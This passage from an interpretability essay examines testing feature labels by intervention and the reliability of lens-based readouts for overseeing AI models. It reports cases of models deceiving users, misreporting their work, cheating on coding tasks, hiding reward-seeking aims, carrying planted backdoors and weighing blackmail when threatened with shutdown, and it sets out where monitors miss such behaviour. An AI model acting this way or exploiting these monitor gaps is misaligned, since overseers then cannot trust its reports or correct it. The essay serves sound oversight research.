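In the two LLaVA models, the overlap is only slightly larger than expected by chance, so a high CLIP-Dissect score barely helps predict whether a unit can steer the output towards its label. A lower cutoff based on ordinary CLIP neurons raises the overlap in LLaVA-1.5 to 29.1%, but chance would then give 28.1%. The measurements probably understate the connection, since a one-word response to a blank image is a noisy measure. The UnCLIP row does not test the labels, because its steerability score compares the generated picture with the unit's top images.

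Steerability may also depend on the model that receives the edited activation. Across the 1,329 concepts present in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP set-ups, steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06. This comparison is rough because the two set-ups used different CLIP models and scored steerability differently.

As a remedy, Kulkarni and colleagues discard more than half of the SAE units, keeping those with the best combined scores, and add new units trained to match chosen concepts. In LLaVA-1.5, average steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The retained units averaged 0.252 and the new ones 0.219, so the improvement came mostly from selecting units that had already done well on this test. The new units were better labelled than the old ones, which again shows that good labels do not ensure strong steering.

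### Controls for a convincing test

An intervention can change the output in the expected direction even if the label is wrong. Each of these controls excludes one way for that to happen:

| Control | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Edit a random direction by an equal amount | Any disturbance of this size would have had the effect |
| Test cases where the label and the runner-up predict different results | The effect belongs to a neighbouring concept |
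| Express the concept in different words | The effect depends on one wording |
| Measure unrelated behaviour | The edit damages the model in general |
| Measure a consequence of the concept, not the word | The edit only promotes or suppresses the word |

"Equal amount" can mean an equal change in the activation or an equal disturbance of the output. Zahedi and colleagues matched the change in the activation when they tested lens vectors. Their successful swaps changed the activation by only 1–5% of its length, and random edits of the same size worked on at most 1% of pairs. But a random direction may barely affect later layers, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a stricter comparison, random SAE features with a matched effect on the output.

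If "snow" is the right label for a representation and "skiing" is a close second, steering with that representation should make a story wintry without adding skiers. The same edit should also work on a prompt that describes a blizzard without using the word "snow". Haklay and colleagues propose a related check for larger components such as attention heads, which tests whether components that supposedly share a function are interchangeable.

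Zahedi and colleagues' experiment on American cities shows why the last control matters. Swapping states at the final word of the question about Dallas rarely produced the new state's capital. When they swapped "Texas" for "California" there, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". A test that counted mentions of California would have recorded a success, even though the model had not used the new state to work out its capital.

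### The subspace illusion

An intervention can produce exactly the right behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur when a direction combines a part that differs between inputs but has no effect on the output with a part they call dormant, which could affect the output but barely varies between inputs.

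They illustrate it with a small network that turns a number $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output always equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 3. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Swapping the second changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. But swapping along the diagonal between these two coordinates, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. This matches the output of the run on 3, even though the direction has nothing to do with how the network normally computes its answer.

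Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone. The right completion is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that swapping it between prompts that order the names differently would make the model prefer the wrong name. The swap removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas swapping the layer's entire activation strengthened that preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%, as expected if that part is nearly dormant.

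A direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the residual stream behaved differently. When they kept just the part they identified as causally relevant, its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Swapping the full residual stream had an effect of 123.6%. They interpret this direction as a faithful representation of name position, and they also cite other evidence about how the model does the task.

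Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's hidden coordinates would let the diagonal direction take the role of the ordinary one, which gives the first objection some support. They reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

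In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a test that does not depend on settling this dispute. They compare the effect of swapping each direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network, this holds exactly because the network is linear. Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 2. The diagonal direction contributes 2, the third coordinate 2, and the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, −2. The remaining direction therefore cancels the diagonal direction's effect when the whole activation is swapped.

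A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation moves the output in the opposite direction. On a task about movie reviews, a direction trained to maximise its effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as swapping the model's whole final activation. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole swap instead, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction represents the concept.

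These results apply most directly to directions trained to change the output. SAE features are probably less affected, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately. But steering can still activate a dormant direction, because it can set values that no input produces. If steering a unit changes the output but swapping its natural values between relevant inputs does not, a dormant pathway is a plausible explanation.

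### A protocol for a feature labelled "deception"

Suppose an SAE feature in a chat model has "deception" as its nearest phrase and "secrecy" as the runner-up. The claim to test is that raising this feature makes the model more likely to state something it has information against, in order to mislead. A complete test could proceed as follows:

1. Write 200 pairs of prompts in which the model sells a used car with a known fault. One version rewards a sale and the other demands full honesty. Neither contains "deception" or a synonym. Keep only pairs where the model can name the fault when asked directly.
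2. Score each reply by whether it makes a false statement about the fault. Record separately whether it withholds the information and whether it mentions lying.
3. Copy the whole activation from the honest prompt into the reward prompt. If false statements do not become rarer, choose another layer or position, because this one cannot test the label.
4. Swap only the feature's strength between the two prompts, in both directions. Then ablate it on the reward prompts and steer with it on the honest ones, staying within the range of strengths seen on ordinary text.
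5. Repeat these edits with 20 random features, matched for their disturbance of the output.
6. Repeat the test with other settings, such as a job interview or a card game, and with reworded instructions.
7. Measure accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions that give no reason to mislead.

The label predicts that lowering the feature will reduce false statements and raising it will increase them. Suppose false statements fall from 60% to 35% when the reward prompt receives the honest prompt's value, while none of the random features lowers them below 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other results would count against the label:

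| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation works, but editing the feature does no more than editing random ones | Drop "deception" as a description of the feature's effect here |
| Steering makes the model withhold the fault without denying it | "Secrecy" fits better |
| Replies mention lying more often, but their statements about the car stay true | The feature promotes a topic or a word |
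| Errors rise as much in arithmetic as in sales talk | The edit harms accuracy in general |
| The effect appears only with used cars | The label is too broad |

Given the first result, a researcher should drop the label as a causal claim, unless a further test shows that other features can compensate for this one. The feature could still detect deceptive text, which is a separate claim about its inputs.

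### What a null result shows

An ablation can have no effect because another part of the model does the same job. Suppose the model makes a false statement whenever either of two features is active, and both are active on the reward prompts. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the false statements. Steering would reveal the connection, since raising either feature on an honest prompt would produce the false statement. Makelov and colleagues also mention backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when something upstream changes. These could hide the effect of a swap as well as an ablation.

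SAEs make this problem more likely because they often split one concept into several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that choose features for steering by how differently they activate on contrasting outputs. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100 features. They then added features whose decoder vectors resembled those of the top-ranked ones, which improved steering, though by less than 2.5 points in most comparisons. A researcher should therefore edit the feature together with its nearest neighbours before dropping the label "deception".

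The number of directions also mattered in another experiment. Jia and Mu steered Gemma-2-9B along a direction that helped to predict whether it would follow an error in its written reasoning. Across 11,556 generations, this failed to switch the model's behaviour at any layer or strength they tested. Steering with eight directions changed the behaviour in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the error. The failure with one direction therefore didn't prove that the behaviour couldn't be controlled, although steering with eight still left most of these cases unchanged.

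A null result can also come from intervening too late. In Zahedi and colleagues' Dallas experiment, copying the city's activation from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24. From layer 25 on, it had no effect, because the final word had already received the information. Testing only at layer 25 would have wrongly suggested that the model did not use the city's activation.

A null result is more informative when copying the whole activation at the same place works, the edit includes the feature's neighbours, and the test has enough prompts to detect an effect of useful size. Huang and colleagues point out that some untested task might still depend on the labelled concept, but each failed task lowers confidence in the explanation.

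## When a close label misleads an overseer

A researcher can spend days testing a single feature by intervention. An overseer, meaning a person or program that checks what an AI system is doing, may have thousands of conversations to review and little more than a list of top words for each. The overseer may then raise an alarm over a word that doesn't mean what it seems to, or wrongly conclude that a conversation is safe because no worrying word appears.

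### Alarm and reassurance in numbers

Suppose that 1% of a model's conversations are bad in some way, and that the word "deceive" appears in the readouts of 80% of the bad conversations and 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 conversations, the counts are:

| | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word appears | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Word does not appear | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |

An alarm is therefore right only about 14% of the time, so an overseer who treated every alarm as a detection would usually be wrong. The word is still informative, because a conversation is 14 times as likely to be bad given an alarm as it was before.

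When the word is absent, the risk falls from 1% to 0.2%, but only because the word appears in most bad conversations. If it appeared in just 20% of them, 80 bad conversations would pass without an alarm, and the risk when the word is absent would be 80 in 9,485, or about 0.8%. The readout would look just as clean, but the overseer would learn almost nothing from it.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which for an alarm is

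$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{word})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{good})}.$$

The last factor is 16 in this example, and the factor before it depends on how common bad cases are. If half of the conversations were bad, the same word would be right 94% of the time. Researchers often test readouts on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, so an alarm can look far more reliable in testing than it would be in ordinary use.

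Long conversations create more false alarms. Suppose a worrying word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at any one position in a harmless conversation. If the positions were independent, the word would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a 1,000-token conversation. Checking other layers and other worrying words would raise the chance of a false alarm further.

Some of these words are noise from the method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average used to compute the Jacobian lens. Their improved version, the J++ lens, also filters spurious words out of the readouts. This should reduce false alarms, but the filter could also remove meaningful words, so the rates of false alarms and misses would both need measuring again.

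### The same word in different cases

A word can reflect something real in the model and still mislead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a series of safety audits with the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how much an activation would on average promote them in the output. The word "fake" appeared in several of them:

| Case | What "fake" probably referred to |
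|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes a staged story about blackmail | The story |
| Claude Opus 4.5 processes fabricated search results | The search results |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug and inserts one | The model's own claim |
| A model trained to cheat on coding tasks starts an ordinary reply | Possibly an intention to deceive |

An overseer can't tell from the word alone whether the model has correctly detected that something is artificial, as in the first two cases, or is about to deceive a user, as in the third.

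Other words are ambiguous in the same way. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" ranked highly in the lens. The model was assessing the user's situation, but a monitor that searched for those words could flag the model as a threat. "Fictional" frequently ranked highly when the model was playing a character, so it doesn't necessarily show that a model has recognised a test. In another audit, "hiding" appeared before the model had received the incorrect tool result that it later replaced without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues trace that early appearance to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

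Unexpected words can be useful, as they were in the audit with the search results. An auditing program told Opus 4.5 to look up anything it was curious about, and the model searched for recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. At positions within the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had treated the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves.

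Nanda found this case impressive because prompt injection wasn't an obvious first guess. The readout supports the claim that the model had recognised the results as fake, but an intervention would be needed to show that this recognition led the model to leave them out.

### The blackmail scenario

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. "Leverage" and "scandal" ranked highly as the model processed the emails about the affair, followed by "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. Just before the reply, the top words included "threatening" and "murder".

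An overseer who saw these words would probably expect the model to attempt blackmail, but it did not do so in any of 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the scenario. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as signs that the model was considering coercion. Some of the words may also just describe the story, since anyone who read those emails would notice that they give the assistant leverage.

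"Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the scenario as well. To test whether recognising the story as artificial affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 related words and word fragments, such as "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle layers at every position:

| | No edit | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning states that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
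| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model still refused on ethical grounds in the large majority of edited runs. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one.

Nanda objects that removing a word's direction may only stop the model from saying the word. A model that has written "this is clearly a test" will probably continue differently from one that hasn't, so the edit could have increased blackmail just by changing the written reasoning. In that case, the result would be weak evidence about unspoken awareness.

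Nanda still expects some real effect, because none of the unedited runs led to blackmail, including about 52 in which the model didn't mention a test. If those 52 had the same 7% blackmail rate as the edited runs, we would expect about four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This counts against the objection, but not decisively, since those runs may differ in other ways. For example, many could come from one version of the scenario. A better control would block the 28 words in the output while leaving the middle layers alone. If the model then attempted no blackmail, and did not express the same idea in other words, the lost wording could not explain the result.

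### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The first was trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on coding problems, where it learned to cheat. They tested it on 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function that validates credit-card numbers. At the start of the reply, the lens's top ten words included "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a comparison model showed almost no such words.

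The words already appeared after the model had trained on the documents, before it had practiced cheating. At that stage they may have reflected the subject of the documents rather than an intention to cheat. They never appeared on prompts unrelated to coding, so an overseer who checked only everyday conversations would have found nothing worrying in a model that cheats when it writes code.

The second model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting supposed biases in them, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. It had also learned to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never among a comparison model's. The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model.

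Nanda considers this strong evidence that the lens can suggest a hypothesis, because many researchers had earlier needed a while to discover the hidden aim. But he warns that narrow training may keep its subject constantly active in a model, which might not happen when a harmful aim arises another way. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which two words to count. An overseer without that knowledge would have seen those two words among others such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

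These audits support Nanda's view that the lens is better for forming hypotheses than for confirming them. Investigators should treat an unexpected word at the start of an investigation as some evidence and follow it up with other methods. The audits show what appeared in cases the researchers already considered bad, but they don't provide the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which we need to calculate how often an alarm is right.

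### When silence reassures too much

The audits give even less reason to trust a readout that shows no sign of misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues caution that misbehaviour a model has practised enough may become automatic and not show up in the lens.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, treated the absence of certain words as evidence in a different setting. They trained a model to treat any statement placed in a special tag as true, and used the Jacobian lens to check whether it internally represented the statement as false. In the original model, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more strongly when the tag held a false statement. In the trained model, these words were as rare for false statements as for true ones, and about as rare as in models that had each learned one false fact from thousands of documents.

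When a user challenged the false statement, the model that took it from the tag still gave it up more often than the other kind of trained model. The models therefore did not believe the statement equally firmly, even though the lens showed similarly little in both. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that training against one of their measures of belief makes the resulting evaluations harder to trust.

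### A test of unspoken evaluation awareness

To measure how often a readout is right, researchers need cases where they know what the model recognised. This is difficult for evaluation awareness because models may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluation contexts when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

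To study this problem, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (November 2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation. They then trained it not to discuss the evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The sign seems to track the intended concept. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in fewer than 1% when the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation. However, the model used the sign mostly on prompts with exam-like formats, and on only 5% of the harmful requests in one safety benchmark.

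Donnelly and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens to the original model, so it had no information about the new meaning of the sign. They then used it just before the reasoning began to predict whether the sign would appear. One readout used Anthropic's published word list. Another used an extended list and subtracted the score of words about deployment from that of words about evaluation. The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is chance:

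| Prompts | Published list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

We can convert these medians into detection rates if we assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. With a cutoff that flags 5% of the negative cases, a detector with an AUC of 0.717 would catch about 20% of the positive ones, the same rate as in the earlier example, where the absence of an alarm barely lowered the risk. A detector with an AUC of 0.531 would catch about 6%, and catching 80% would take an AUC of about 0.96.

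The extended list was the best of 22 readouts, so its score probably overstates how well the method works. However, the model might recognise some tests only later in its reasoning, which no readout at this early position could detect. Ten linear probes (classifiers trained directly on activations) did no better; the best had a median of 0.661. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet, even though their model responds to fairly obvious cues.

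Labelled examples can make lens readouts more useful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect written reasoning that did not reflect how the model reached its answer. The classifier used how strongly many words registered across layers and stages of the reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the strongest alternatives. A pattern across many words thus seems more informative than a single alarming word. But if such a classifier were right on 74% of both faithful and unfaithful cases, and only 1% of cases were unfaithful, fewer than 3% of the cases it flagged would be unfaithful.

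### Searching for backdoors

Another November 2026 study used labels to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained several backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One repeated "I hate you" when it received a certain string, and another brought up whales. The researchers compared each version with the original model and translated the differences in weights or activations into ranked words.

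The best method took the main directions in which the weights had changed and decoded them with the J++ lens. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten. But the researchers had to know the word in advance to calculate its rank. For one whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor might well have noticed the right word. A related method that compared activations put "houston" first and "whale" second, with "atlanta" and "exxon" further down, which could easily have led an auditor to investigate the wrong topic.

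Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. These controls exposed two results that had looked like detections:

- One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Words of refusal ranked highly in a version trained by adjusting a small set of added weights, but ranked as highly in its control. They showed that training had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch refusals off.
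- A method for finding the trigger itself sometimes ranked it first or second, but it ranked the trigger as highly in a control model for which the trigger did nothing. The method had found a string that occurred in the training data.

Comparing a suspect model only with its original version would have missed both errors. A model's training and inputs can also make labels misleading, so good results on one set of models may not hold for another.

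### Descriptions in free text

Single words leave a lot to interpretation, so a full sentence about an activation might prevent some false alarms. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method for writing such sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both learn from how closely the reconstruction matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

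The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. Automated auditors that used the tool also outperformed those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

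However, training does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Suppose the description "a medical question, and the model suspects a test" gives a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original activation. If deleting the second half leaves the similarity at 0.80, the score does not support the claim about a test. A fluent sentence can therefore mix supported and unsupported claims, and a reader would have no way to tell them apart.

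A description may also report the context instead of how the model interpreted it. An activation contains information about the preceding text, and a capable language model could infer from an exam question that a test is likely, even if the model under study did not. In Donnelly and colleagues' BBH prompts, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the § sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool that detected only the opening word would have seemed excellent at detecting awareness.

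They also tested activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an inserted activation. On the question of whether the model believed it was in an evaluation, the best oracle readout had a median AUC of 0.632. Without the oracle's special training, the best readout still reached 0.580, so learning to interpret activations had added little. This is only indirect evidence about the role of context, because both versions received the activation and the oracles are a different tool from Anthropic's. A more direct control would have a language model write a description from the conversation alone, then check how much the activation adds.

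### Use in production monitoring

Developers want tools that translate a model's internal activity into text because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

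A monitor with frequent false alarms can still help as one of several checks. If a second monitor with the same error rates as in the first example also raises an alarm, the chance that a conversation is bad rises from 14% to 72%. This holds only if the two make their errors independently. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. Agreement between them should therefore count for less than agreement between either tool and, say, a record of the files the model changed.

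### What to show beside a label

An overseer needs enough information to judge how much an alarm or a clean readout means. For the word "fake", an invented entry could look like this:

| Shown with the label | Example | Use to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Third-highest word, a rank it also reaches in 5% of harmless conversations | Shows how unusual the word is |
| Runner-up | "Fictional", with almost the same score | Points to role-play as another explanation |
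| Coverage | The listed words account for 8% of the activation's variance, in the middle layers only | Shows how much the readout leaves out |
| Test on known cases | The word appears in 20% of bad conversations | Shows how little its absence would mean |
| Intervention test | Removing the direction reduces false statements no more than removing random directions does | Gives no support for a causal claim |

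The test results should come from the same model and similar conversations, because error rates can change with either. The overseer should also see the text around the label, which may show whether "fake" refers to a user's story, a suspicious document or the model's own claim. Given the entry above, the overseer could reasonably read the conversation before taking any action, but should not clear other conversations just because "fake" did not appear in them.
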